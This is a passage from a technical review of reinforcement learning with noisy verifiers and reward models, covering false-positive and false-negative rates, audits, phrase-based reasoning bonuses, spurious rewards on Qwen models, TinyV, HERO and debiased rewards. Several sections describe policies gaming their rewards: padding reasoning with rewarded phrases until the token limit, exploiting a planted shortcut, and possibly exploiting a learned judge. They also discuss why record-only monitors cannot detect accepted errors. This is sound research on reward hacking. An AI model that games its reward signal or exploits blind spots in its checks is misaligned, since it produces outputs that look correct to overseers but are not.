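The theorem also assumes a fixed policy, although Agrawal and colleagues apply its conclusion to reinforcement learning. Training that raises p also raises the ceiling. At p = 0.9, even the verifier with rates (0.4, 0.1) has a ceiling of 0.95. Hard prompts are the greater problem, because at p = 0.05 the verifier with rates (0.1, 0.4) has a ceiling of only 0.24. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in practice. When human experts rechecked accepted responses, they found a higher share of false positives on prompts that had needed more attempts to produce an accepted response.

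When a reward model gives continuous scores, a system usually submits the top-scoring response. Iyengar shows that the ceiling is then the share of good responses at the very top of the score range, so this share matters more than the average error rates on either side of a threshold. Consulting more judges may not help, because judges often make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling whenever it raises the acceptance rate of poor responses by a larger factor than that of good ones. Iyengar found that this happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. A discount applied only when a second judge disapproves would therefore miss many errors that the two judges share.

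Agrawal and colleagues also developed PRISM, a training method to reduce false positives in process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They trace many of these errors to unbalanced data. In PRM800K, a common training set, 73 per cent of the steps are correct but only 14 per cent of the full solutions are, so a model that labels each step separately learns to label too many steps correct. PRISM instead trains the model on pairs of possible next steps, using the Bradley–Terry loss to make the correct step score higher. It creates harder pairs without new human labels by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong next step, since it comes too early. Training starts with pairs the model already separates easily and moves on to closer ones.

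On the benchmark PRMBench, PRISM cut the false-positive rate from 69 to 47 per cent and raised the false-negative rate from 4 to 13 per cent. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with PRISM's scores solved 42.5 per cent of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, compared with 31.2 per cent for one trained with the original scores. Results on two of the other five benchmarks were slightly worse. J also rose, from 0.26 to 0.40, so the experiment doesn't show that false positives matter more than false negatives at equal J. PRISM retrains the reward model, so it is an alternative to reward shaping.

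### Errors that depend on the response

The flip model assumes that every poor response has the same chance of acceptance and that errors are independent. Neither assumption holds for a learned reward model, which is normally a fixed function of the text. It gives the same response the same score every time and tends to misjudge similar responses in similar ways, so sampling more responses does not average out its errors. If the policy learns to exploit these errors, the false-positive rate rises during training, and a value of J measured beforehand may soon be out of date. Gupta and Joshi note that no mean-field analysis yet covers such errors under GRPO.

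A run by Plesner and colleagues shows how such a failure might look. They replaced unit tests with a judge, a 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted whether code would pass. The judge's reward kept rising, while the reward from real tests on validation problems peaked at 0.70, then fell to 0.65. Training with real tests ended at 0.88. The judge scored training problems and the real tests scored validation problems, so the comparison doesn't prove that the policy exploited the judge.

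Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training with a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. They divide responses into correct, wrongly accepted and rejected ones, and study training in small, exact gradient steps. Correct and wrongly accepted responses get the same reward, so the objective does not favour the correct ones.

Their simplest example has one prompt and one response of each kind, and the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each response. If g and h are the probabilities of the correct and the wrongly accepted response, the log of the ratio h/g changes at the rate

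(1 − g − h)(h − g).

Whichever accepted response is more common at the start therefore grows relative to the other. Suppose the policy starts with 10 per cent correct, 30 per cent wrongly accepted and 60 per cent rejected. As training moves probability away from the rejected response, the correct share rises to just over 12 per cent, then falls towards zero, while the average reward climbs from 0.4 towards 1. At the start ρ+ is one-third, ρ− is zero and J is 0.67, and J stays positive throughout. If the errors were random flips with the same initial rates, the mean-field theory predicts that the correct response would come to dominate.

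In a neural network, responses share parameters, so their relative frequency is not the only factor. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses, and let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted responses over correct ones. For example, if correct answers are longer than rejected ones and padded wrong answers are longer still, learning to write more could help the padded answers most, even if they are rare. The second term is never negative and, other things being equal, grows with q, so accepted errors can reinforce their own growth. A growing q reduces the number of correct responses only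 when the loss from the changing mix exceeds the gain from rising total acceptance.

### What reward feedback cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a designer cannot detect these errors from the training record alone, even if it contains every prompt, response, reward and policy update. Two tasks can have the same verifier and starting policy and differ only in which accepted responses are truly correct. Given the same random choices, training on either task produces the same record.

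A monitor that uses only the record therefore cannot detect whether accepted errors exist. Even if the designer knows that they exist, such a monitor is not guaranteed to identify them. No adjustment based on the record is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses, because the two could be swapped without changing the record. This applies to a KL penalty and to any discount computed only from scores and the policy's probabilities.

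These are worst-case results, and knowledge about the task can overcome them. A designer who knows that correct answers rarely have a certain feature can discount responses that have it. The same applies to bonuses, since the record doesn't show which rejected responses were good either.

### What audits add

An audit reveals whether an accepted response is correct. The most direct way to use audits is to subtract a fixed amount λ from the reward of every response found to be wrong, which is a discount based on the true label. Moya and colleagues tested the equivalent update on a small neural policy in a simulated task. It reduced accepted errors, but at first it also reduced correct responses. Even a discount that targets only real errors can have this side effect when the same parameters affect both correct and wrong responses.

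Their alternative, projected audit correction, removes the part of this update that would change how fast total acceptance grows. Any probability the correction takes from accepted errors must then go to correct responses. Their guarantee requires that audits cover all accepted errors, that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward's push towards those errors, and that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Partial audits can work if the errors they find point the update in roughly the right direction.

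Moya and colleagues tried the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, in a task of replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were right. After ordinary GRPO training, 99.4 per cent of responses passed the verifier but only 2.2 per cent were correct. With the correction, 97.2 per cent were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response, and 95.2 per cent when they audited a quarter of them. The task had a single planted shortcut, and the audits always gave the right label. On open-ended text, an audit would be a judgement about quality, and its errors could distort the correction.

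## The trial of a bonus for reasoning phrases on low-scored responses

An audit needs someone who knows the right answer. Lv and colleagues tried to get information about low-scored responses with much less work, using a program that looks for phrases such as "we know that" in the text a model writes before its answer. They got the idea from two experiments on mathematics, where a program can check answers.

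### Training on flipped rewards

The first experiment measured how many wrong rewards training can tolerate. Lv and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 57,000 mathematics problems. The policy wrote four responses to each problem, and a program gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the key and 0 if it did not. They then reversed the rewards for a random share of the problems, so that every wrong answer to those problems earned 1 and every right answer earned 0.

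Without reversals, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 75.85 per cent. With 40 per cent of questions reversed, it still peaked at 72.02 per cent. Scores on two harder tests, GPQA and the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, fluctuated more, and the run with 20 per cent reversed peaked higher than the run without reversals. With 50 per cent reversed, the reward carries no information about correctness, and training collapsed.

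Lv and colleagues suspected that rewarding wrong answers does little harm because they often contain useful reasoning. The theory of random errors provides a simpler explanation. Reversing 40 per cent of rewards makes both error rates 0.4 and J 0.2, so learning should slow but not stop. However, Lv and colleagues saw little slowdown at the lower reversal rates.

A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, also tolerated 40 per cent reversals, though it learned more slowly. But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero at 30 per cent. Gupta and Joshi point out that J was 0.4 in that run, which should only have slowed learning.

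PPO's baseline may be part of the reason. When a weak model gets all four responses to a question wrong, a reversal changes all four rewards from 0 to 1. GRPO gets no signal in either case because the four rewards are equal. PPO's value function can't predict which questions the researchers will reverse, so its estimate settles near 0.3. The four wrong responses then get an advantage of about 0.7 if the question is reversed and about −0.3 if it isn't. These advantages average out to zero, but they add noise, and a model that rarely answers correctly has little signal to outweigh it.

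### A reward for phrases alone

Lv and colleagues tested whether the reasoning itself was worth rewarding by giving rewards without checking answers. They picked 40 phrases that appeared often in the outputs of the model trained on clean rewards, and gave the policy a reward of 1/40, or 0.025, for each appearance, up to a total of 1. They call this the reasoning pattern reward (RPR). The phrases include "we need to", "let me check", "alternatively", "does not work", "therefore" and "for example". They did not tune the number of phrases or the reward for each appearance.

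The paper describes the phrase count in two different ways. According to the text, the policy earns 0.025 each time a listed phrase appears, so it could earn the maximum by repeating "wait" forty times. The example code only checks whether each phrase is present, so "wait" adds 0.025 once and the maximum requires using all 40 phrases. Both versions tend to give longer texts a larger bonus.

A repetition penalty is meant to stop the policy from writing "we know that" over and over. The example code counts the distinct 20-word sequences that occur more than once, divides by the total number of 20-word sequences, and subtracts the result from the phrase score. The penalty is about 0.5 for a long passage written twice, but it shrinks with further repeats because the total grows while the number of distinct sequences stays the same. It is about 0.1 for the same passage written ten times, and about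 0.005 for 600 words of nothing but "we know that". This flaw is harmless if the program checks only whether a phrase appears, because repeats then earn nothing. But the policy could have exploited it if the training runs counted every occurrence and used this penalty.

With the phrase reward alone, Qwen-2.5-7B peaked at 70.21 per cent on MATH-500, close to the 75.85 per cent it reached with correct rewards. Of all the rewards that Lv and colleagues tried, the phrase reward gave the 3-billion-parameter model its highest peak score on AIME.

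The gains did not last. Later in training, the policy kept going back over finished steps until it hit the 4,096-token limit, often without giving a final answer. In one example, it continued reasoning after finding the right answer. The repetition penalty did not prevent this because the policy approached the problem differently each time. Without an answer check, the policy can exploit a phrase reward by producing more phrases, since they are rewarded whether or not they help.

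Lv and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the ability it needed after pretraining, and that reinforcement learning brings this ability out by rewarding useful patterns of reasoning.

### Adding the phrase score to a reward model

On open-ended questions, a reward model has to replace the answer checker, and its errors are no longer under the researchers' control. Lv and colleagues used the phrase score to correct some of them. For each response, the scheme works as follows:

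1. The policy writes its thinking and then its answer, with tags that separate the two.
2. The reward model reads the conversation and the answer, but not the thinking, and returns a score r.
3. If r is at or above the threshold τ, the reward is r.
4. If r is below τ, a program computes the phrase score s of the thinking, and the reward becomes r + αs.

They set τ to 0.5, the midpoint of the reward model's scale, and the weight α to 0.1. The bonus adds negligible computing time and memory.

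The program never reads the answer, so a high phrase score can't show that the reward model misjudged it. The scheme relies on Lv and colleagues' explicit assumption that responses with better reasoning patterns are more likely to be good.

The scheme also pays a bonus to true negatives, the poor responses that deserve their low scores. Lv and colleagues defend this by citing their mathematics experiments, which they believe showed that responses with wrong answers still contain reasoning worth rewarding. This defence is weak because a positive J can explain why training still worked despite the reversed rewards, even if the reasoning in wrong answers is worthless. The results with the phrase reward do show that rewarding phrases can help without checking the answer, but only for a time and only in mathematics.

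A second worry is that the bonus might bring back the endless reasoning, but Lv and colleagues report no such collapse when they added the phrase score to a reward model's score. One likely reason is that the bonus can never exceed 0.1, so the policy has much more to gain from a clearly better answer than from extra phrases.

They also considered the opposite correction, a discount on high scores for responses that lack the phrases, but decided against it because they saw no good way to set its size. A heavy discount could cut the reward almost to zero for a response that gets full marks from the reward model but contains none of the phrases. The phrases would then matter more than the answer, and the policy might again reason until it runs out of space. Lv and colleagues did not try a discount as small as their bonus.

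### Results on open-ended questions

The trial used HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset of 40,500 requests for help in many subjects. Each comes with two responses that annotators compared for helpfulness. Lv and colleagues trained a reward model from Qwen-2.5-7B and saved versions with 65, 75 and 85 per cent accuracy on held-out data. They trained policies for 200 steps with each version alone, and again with the bonus added to the 65 and 85 per cent versions.

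GPT-4o compared two policies by judging which gave the better answer to each of 200 held-out questions. It judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. The net win rate is the share of questions a policy wins minus the share it loses. Three graduate students judged the same comparisons and declared fewer ties than GPT-4o, but their judgements led to the same conclusions.

| Comparison between policies | Net win rate of the first |
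|---|---|
| 85% reward model against 75% | 4 points |
| 85% reward model against 65% | 25 points |
| 85% reward model against 65% with the bonus | 8 points |
| Reward model with the bonus against the same model without it | up to 30 points |

The bonus closed about two-thirds of the gap in results between the least and most accurate reward models, and also improved results with the most accurate one. With 200 questions, the standard error of a net win rate is at most about 7 points, so the choice of test questions could explain the leads of 4 and 8 points but not those of 25 and 30. This calculation leaves out differences between training runs, and Lv and colleagues report no repeated runs.

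Greater variance in the scores can't explain the bonus's effect, because the bonus slightly reduced the variance, from 0.067 to 0.065 for the 65 per cent model and from 0.194 to 0.189 for the 85 per cent model. An increase alone might have helped, since earlier work had found that a reward model is more effective for training when its scores vary more, and the 65 per cent model's scores varied much less than the 85 per cent model's.

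The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B failed without the bonus. Its responses grew longer at first and then shrank to a few tokens. With the bonus added to the more accurate reward models, it kept writing out its reasoning. The evidence is the length of the responses and two sample outputs, a lesson plan on statistical charts and a physics problem. Lv and colleagues give no win rate against the version trained without the bonus, though an answer of a few tokens would rarely be useful.

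### The bonus applied to the four responses

The earlier example of four responses to one prompt shows how the bonus works. B is the good response that the reward model undervalues, and C is the poor one that it overvalues. The last three columns give the reward for different values of α.

| Response | Reward-model score | Phrase score | α = 0.1 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
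| B (good) | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| C (poor) | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D (poor) | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

At α = 0.1, the value Lv and colleagues used, B rises only to 0.36 and stays far below C. With the group mean as the baseline, B's advantage rises from −0.20 to about −0.17 and C's falls only from +0.20 to +0.17, so training still suppresses B.

At α = 1, B overtakes C, but D, a poor response that was scored correctly, ties with C. B also overtakes A, a good response with nearly as many phrases, because A scored too high to receive a bonus. At α = 0.8, every advantage has the right sign: +0.08 for A, +0.06 for B, −0.02 for C and −0.12 for D. But a designer would have to know which responses were good to find that value, and it would not suit other prompts. For example, if D's phrase score were 0.7 instead of 0.5, α = 0.8 would raise D above C.

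The threshold can also distort the ranking of responses. A response that scores 0.49 with a phrase score of 0.5 rises to 0.54, ahead of a response that scores 0.51 and gets no bonus, even if the second contains more of the phrases. A bonus that shrank to zero as the score approached 0.5 would avoid this jump.

With α at 0.1, the bonus cannot raise a response that scores below 0.40 to 0.50, so it cannot correct false negatives as severe as B. It can lift a low-scored response above a high-scored one only when the first scores between 0.40 and 0.50 and the second between 0.50 and 0.60. A less accurate reward model, whose scores cluster around 0.5, probably puts more responses in this range. For most responses, the bonus instead changes the order among low scores, in favour of those with more reasoning phrases. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty probably does not describe this trial,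 because Lv and colleagues kept nearly the same settings for HelpSteer3 as for mathematics.

### Repair, or a reward for longer reasoning?

Lv and colleagues describe the bonus as compensating for false negatives. Judges preferred the answers of policies trained with it, but the results do not show that it worked by correcting the reward model's errors. The researchers did not measure how many of the low-scored responses were good, or whether the good ones had higher phrase scores than the poor ones.

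The way they chose α suggests another explanation. They started with α = 1 and saw little change in training measures such as average response length. They then tried smaller values and settled on 0.1 because responses became much longer, which they took as a sign that the policy was reasoning differently. So they selected the weight for its effect on length rather than for how well it separated good responses from poor ones. Oddly, a bonus ten times larger had less effect on length, and the paper does not explain why.

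Longer reasoning may have improved the answers regardless of which responses received the bonus. It may also have led to more detailed answers, which judges tend to like. The criteria given to both GPT-4o and the students included the amount of information, although the students were told not to prefer an answer just because it was longer. In the printed examples from the 85 per cent reward model, the policy trained with the bonus wrote more detailed code and comments.

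A run that gave the phrase bonus to every response, whatever its score, would test whether the threshold matters. The threshold makes little difference in the four-response example, where the advantages at α = 0.1 are about +0.31, −0.19, +0.18 and −0.30 without it and +0.27, −0.17, +0.17 and −0.28 with it. If the two versions performed equally well in practice, the benefit would come from rewarding phrases in general. A second run could give low-scored responses random bonuses of the same average size to test whether the phrases matter. A third could reward length alone. Lv and colleagues report none of these runs.

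### Spurious rewards on Qwen models

Lv and colleagues tested the bonus only on Qwen models. They left Llama-3.1-8B out of the HelpSteer3 trial because they judged its reasoning too weak. Two weeks after their paper, another group reported that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the reward is unrelated to the right answer.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, from 49.4 per cent. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points, rewarding responses at random by 21.4, and rewarding any answer placed in the required box by 13.8. Spurious rewards like these rarely helped Llama models or OLMo, a family of fully open models.

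Shao and colleagues explored the explanation that training strengthens behaviours the model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its responses, although it could not run the code. The responses with code were more often correct than the rest. After training on spurious rewards, the model wrote code in about 90 per cent or more of its responses.

They also tried rewarding any response that contained the word "python", which is much like rewarding a reasoning phrase. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99 per cent of its responses, and its accuracy rose. Other model families gained little. Making a model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent but cut that of Qwen2.5-7B, the general model that Lv and colleagues used, from 41.6 to 22.2 per cent. Rewarding a phrase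 helps only if the phrase goes with a method that the model is good at.

This may explain part of the phrase reward's success in mathematics. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92 per cent of its responses. It got 40 per cent of those right, compared with 62 per cent of its responses in ordinary language. Nearly all its improvement in training came from questions on which it switched from code to ordinary language. Phrases such as "let me check" and "we can see" are ordinary language, so rewarding them could encourage the same switch. But Lv and colleagues used a different prompt, and their model may not have relied on code to begin with.

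Their results count against the idea that any reward would have done as well. When they reversed half the rewards, which made them random, training collapsed, while the phrase reward took the same model to 70 per cent. A reward for format alone would have been a closer comparison because, like the phrase reward, it doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

### How much of the gain was format?

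Lv and colleagues report that Qwen-2.5-7B began at about 5 per cent on MATH-500, but Shao and colleagues measured 41.6 per cent for the same model. A correct answer can score zero if it isn't in the format the checker accepts, so more than half of the rise from 5 to 70 per cent may reflect learning the format. Measured from 41.6 per cent, the phrase reward adds about 29 points and correct rewards add about 34, so the two gains are still close.

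Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised this objection to seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They found that most of the reported starting scores were much too low compared with official or standardised results. In several papers, the trained model did worse than a properly evaluated untrained one. They argue that better prompts and sampling settings could have produced the same gains without training.

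Shao and colleagues also changed their account. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, they attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping and warn that large gains on Qwen need not reflect real improvements in capability. Clipping is a rule in PPO and GRPO that blocks further changes once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value, typically by a fifth. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can block only decreases. As a result, random rewards end up favouring tokens that were already likely.

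*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its choices. The effect appeared on training data that the researchers believe the model had not already seen.

### Memorised answers or familiar tasks

A model may also have seen the test questions during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 per cent of the questions, and answered 53.6 per cent of the incomplete questions correctly. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced 21.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, none of the three models completed any question exactly.

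Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Because the model rarely produced the exact answer, they graded the reward by how close its answer was to the right number. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards quickly destroyed performance. They conclude that spurious rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers, and list Lv and colleagues' noisy rewards among the methods that do not carry over to Llama or OLMo. They did not test a phrase reward or partly reversed rewards on the new problems.

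*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the same effect inside Qwen2.5 and identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so a newly learned skill also counts as memory.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, dispute the contamination account. They cite Lv and colleagues' finding that strong models tolerate noisy rewards, and test whether this holds for more kinds of reward and for logic puzzles. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with correct, random, incorrect and format rewards. The "Operation" puzzles use newly defined operators, and SynLogic is a collection of harder synthetic puzzles. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

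| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 |
| Correct | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 76.0 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 69.2 |
| Incorrect | 57.0 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 70.0 |
| Format | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 68.8 |

Spurious rewards improved both models on the Operation puzzles, even though neither model could complete a truncated question from them word for word. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that the effect of spurious rewards depends on whether the model can already do the task, which they measure by the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. They call this model–task alignment. On tasks where it was weak, such as mathematics for Llama, spurious rewards mostly failed while correct rewards still worked.

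The results do not fit this account perfectly. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on SynLogic by nearly 9 points, although alignment there was weak. Testing whether a model can complete questions word for word detects only exact memorization, so a model that had practised on very similar puzzles could still pass as uncontaminated. But leaked answers do not easily explain the Llama results on Operation, which show that gains from spurious rewards are not confined to Qwen.

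Both accounts make the mathematics results weaker evidence for the bonus. If Qwen already knew many of the answers, or could already solve most of the problems, a phrase reward needed only to bring out that knowledge or ability, so its success is weak evidence that the phrases identify good reasoning. Neither account explains the HelpSteer3 win rates, because open-ended requests have no single answer to memorise and both policies in each comparison started from the same model. However, those win rates come from only one model family and one dataset.

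### Later work on similar rewards

Lv and colleagues posted their preprint on 28 May 2025 and have not revised it. The later papers in this report that discuss it, by Gupta and Joshi and by two groups each led by a Wu, cover its experiments with reversed rewards but do not test the thresholded bonus.

*REA-RL* (2025) uses a related reward for a different purpose. It trains models to reason more briefly, and a reward for short responses can remove useful self-checking along with the padding. To prevent this, it measures how often "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but" occur relative to the length of the response, counting words that appear close together as one. It penalises only responses whose density of these words falls in the lowest fifth of the training data. Above that level, extra words earn nothing, so the policy has no reason to keep adding them. In Lv and colleagues' trial,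 extra phrases raise the phrase score until it reaches 1.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether the reasoning steps can be verified and whether they affect the final answer, instead of matching phrases. Adding either measure to a reward for correct answers made the reasoning clearer and more relevant. It did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks where the starting model's accuracy was close to zero, because the added reward gave the model no new information about how to solve them.

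## Trials that recheck rejected responses or correct for known error rates

The phrase bonus goes to poor responses as well as good ones. On tasks with an answer key, a designer can do better by having a second model compare each rejected answer with the key. A designer who knows only how often the verifier errs can instead adjust the rewards to be correct on average.

### Rechecking what a rule rejects

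*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) first measured how often a rule-based verifier's rejections were wrong. An open model wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, and Prime Verifier, a program that compares the final answer with the key, checked them. It rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two larger language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5 per cent, were correct, and a manual check of 200 of those 87,000 found only one mistake. Typical false negatives were "k < −5" where the key had the interval (−∞, −5), and a single word where the key had a sentence.

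The 38.5 per cent is the share of rejections that were wrong. The false-negative rate is the same 87,000 divided by all correct answers, including those the rule accepted. If the rule accepted most of the remaining answers, that rate was only about 10 per cent.

False negatives do the most damage on hard problems. Early in GRPO training, the rule marked all eight responses wrong for about half of the prompts, while the language models did so for 35 per cent. The rule's mistakes therefore made all eight rewards identical for about 15 per cent of prompts, which removed the training signal from them.

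TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on 159,000 labelled examples. It reads the question, the answer key and the response's final answer, and judges whether that final answer is correct. It runs only when Prime Verifier rejects an answer, so it can raise a reward from 0 to 1 but never lower one. It lengthens each training step by about 6 per cent. A version that reasons before judging gave similar results but nearly tripled the training time.

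Xu and colleagues trained two models with and without TinyV. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rule | Qwen2.5-7B, rule + TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule + TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
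| Average | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because Prime Verifier tends to reject correct answers to them. Without it, the average gain falls from 2.6 to 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.8 to 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The training problems also favoured TinyV, since all 5,000 had already produced false negatives. But Prime Verifier graded the other three tests, so it may have rejected some correct answers from the models trained with TinyV.

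### How accurate the second model must be

Xu and colleagues do not report how often TinyV accepts a wrong answer. Suppose a second model accepts a share a of the good responses that the rule rejected, and a share f of the poor ones. The false-negative rate falls from ρ− to (1 − a)ρ−, and the false-positive rate rises from ρ+ to ρ+ + f(1 − ρ+). The signal factor J therefore changes by

aρ− − f(1 − ρ+).

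If the rule never accepts a wrong answer and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones, a second model that recovers 90 per cent of those raises J as long as f is below 0.18. This margin is wide if the second model's errors are random, but it gives no protection if the policy learns to produce a kind of wrong answer that the second model reliably accepts. This is less likely with TinyV than with a general judge, because TinyV checks only a short final answer against the answer key.

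A more accurate verifier may improve the trained policy only slightly. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a model that classifies answers far more accurately than the rule-based Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Another system that ran a rule first and then a model gained 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7 per cent.

### Bounding reward-model scores by a rule's verdict

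A reward model can also grade the responses that a rule rejects. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, call their version HERO. It splits the responses to a prompt into accepted and rejected groups, then rescales the reward-model scores r separately within each:

- rejected: −α + 2α × (r − min)/(max − min)
- accepted: 1 − β + 2β × (r − min)/(max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest scores in the group, and β sets the width of a range rather than the strength of a KL penalty. With α and β both at 0.05, rejected responses receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model can reorder responses within a group, but it can't rank a rejected response above an accepted one.

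Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems whose answers the rule could verify, and separately on 2,000 whose answers the rule had failed to verify. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tests.

| Training problems | Tests | Reward model alone | Rule alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy to verify | easy | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| easy to verify | hard | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
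| hard to verify | easy | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| hard to verify | hard | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |

A plain weighted sum of the two rewards scored between 60.2 and 61.4 per cent on HardVerify-Math with three different weights, compared with 73.2 for HERO. A high enough reward-model score can give a wrong answer a larger weighted sum than a correct one.

Tao and colleagues present HERO partly as a way to correct false negatives, but a wrongly rejected response still receives a reward at least 0.9 lower than any accepted response to the same prompt. HERO's largest gain over the rule on hard-to-verify tests also came from training on easy-to-verify problems, where false negatives should be rare. The gain more likely comes from groups in which the rule gives every response the same verdict. The rule alone provides no signal in those groups, but HERO still ranks the responses. In an ablation, grading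 only the rejected responses raised accuracy on hard-to-verify questions from 62.2 to 68.4 per cent.

The bounds have no effect in those groups if training divides by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does. A range of 0.1 then produces advantages as large as the raw scores would, so the policy learns from the reward model alone, including its errors. This is risky on problems that the rule cannot check. When Tao and colleagues trained on such problems with only the reward model, the average reward-model score rose from below 5 to above 40, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75 per cent to nearly zero. HERO avoided such a collapse, but it outperformed training with the reward model alone by a much smaller margin when it trained on these problems.

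### Correcting the average reward

El Mansouri and colleagues correct rewards without rechecking individual responses. With random errors, the average observed reward is ρ+ + J r*. Solving for the true reward r* gives the debiased reward

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ+)/J.

The corrected reward averages 1 for a good response and 0 for a poor one. The formula comes from earlier work on learning from mislabelled data.

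The estimated error rates for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, were 0.020 for ρ+ and 0.392 for ρ−. J is therefore 0.588, and the correction turns a reward of 1 into 1.667 and a reward of 0 into −0.034. The corrected reward averages 1 for a good response, which receives 1.667 with probability 0.608 and −0.034 otherwise. It averages 0 for a poor response, which receives 1.667 with probability 0.020 and −0.034 otherwise.

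With this correction, a good response that the reward model rejects (a false negative) now receives a reward slightly below zero. The compensating increase goes to good responses that the model had already accepted, so no individual false negative benefits.

### Why GRPO cancels the correction

The debiased reward is the old reward multiplied by 1/J and shifted by a constant. Standard GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the shift, and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the factor of 1/J. For example, if the reward model accepts two of five responses, the accepted ones have an advantage of 1.10 and the rejected ones −0.73, with or without debiasing.

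By the same algebra, standard GRPO would cancel another part of HERO, a weight that multiplies all the rewards for a prompt and is larger when the reward-model scores are more spread out. Tao and colleagues nevertheless report that the weight raised accuracy on hard-to-verify questions from 69.4 to 73.2 per cent, so either their code applies it after normalisation or something else produced the difference.

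To keep their correction from cancelling, El Mansouri and colleagues divide by an estimate of how much the true rewards vary. Random errors add to the variance of the debiased rewards, and the added amount is

[p ρ−(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p) ρ+(1 − ρ+)] / J²,

where p is the share of good responses. They estimate p by the mean debiased reward, subtract this amount from the observed variance, and divide the advantages by the square root of the result. The table applies both methods to five responses at the rates for AceMath-7B-RM.

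| Responses accepted | Advantage of an accepted response, standard GRPO | With the variance fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1.79 | 2.38 |
| 2 of 5 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.73 | 1.57 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.45 | depends on a preset minimum |

In the last row the estimated variance is negative, so the method substitutes a small positive minimum. The estimate is right on average, but five responses are too few to make it reliable. Accepted responses still rank above rejected ones, and only the strength of each prompt's effect on training changes.

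### Trials of the debiased reward

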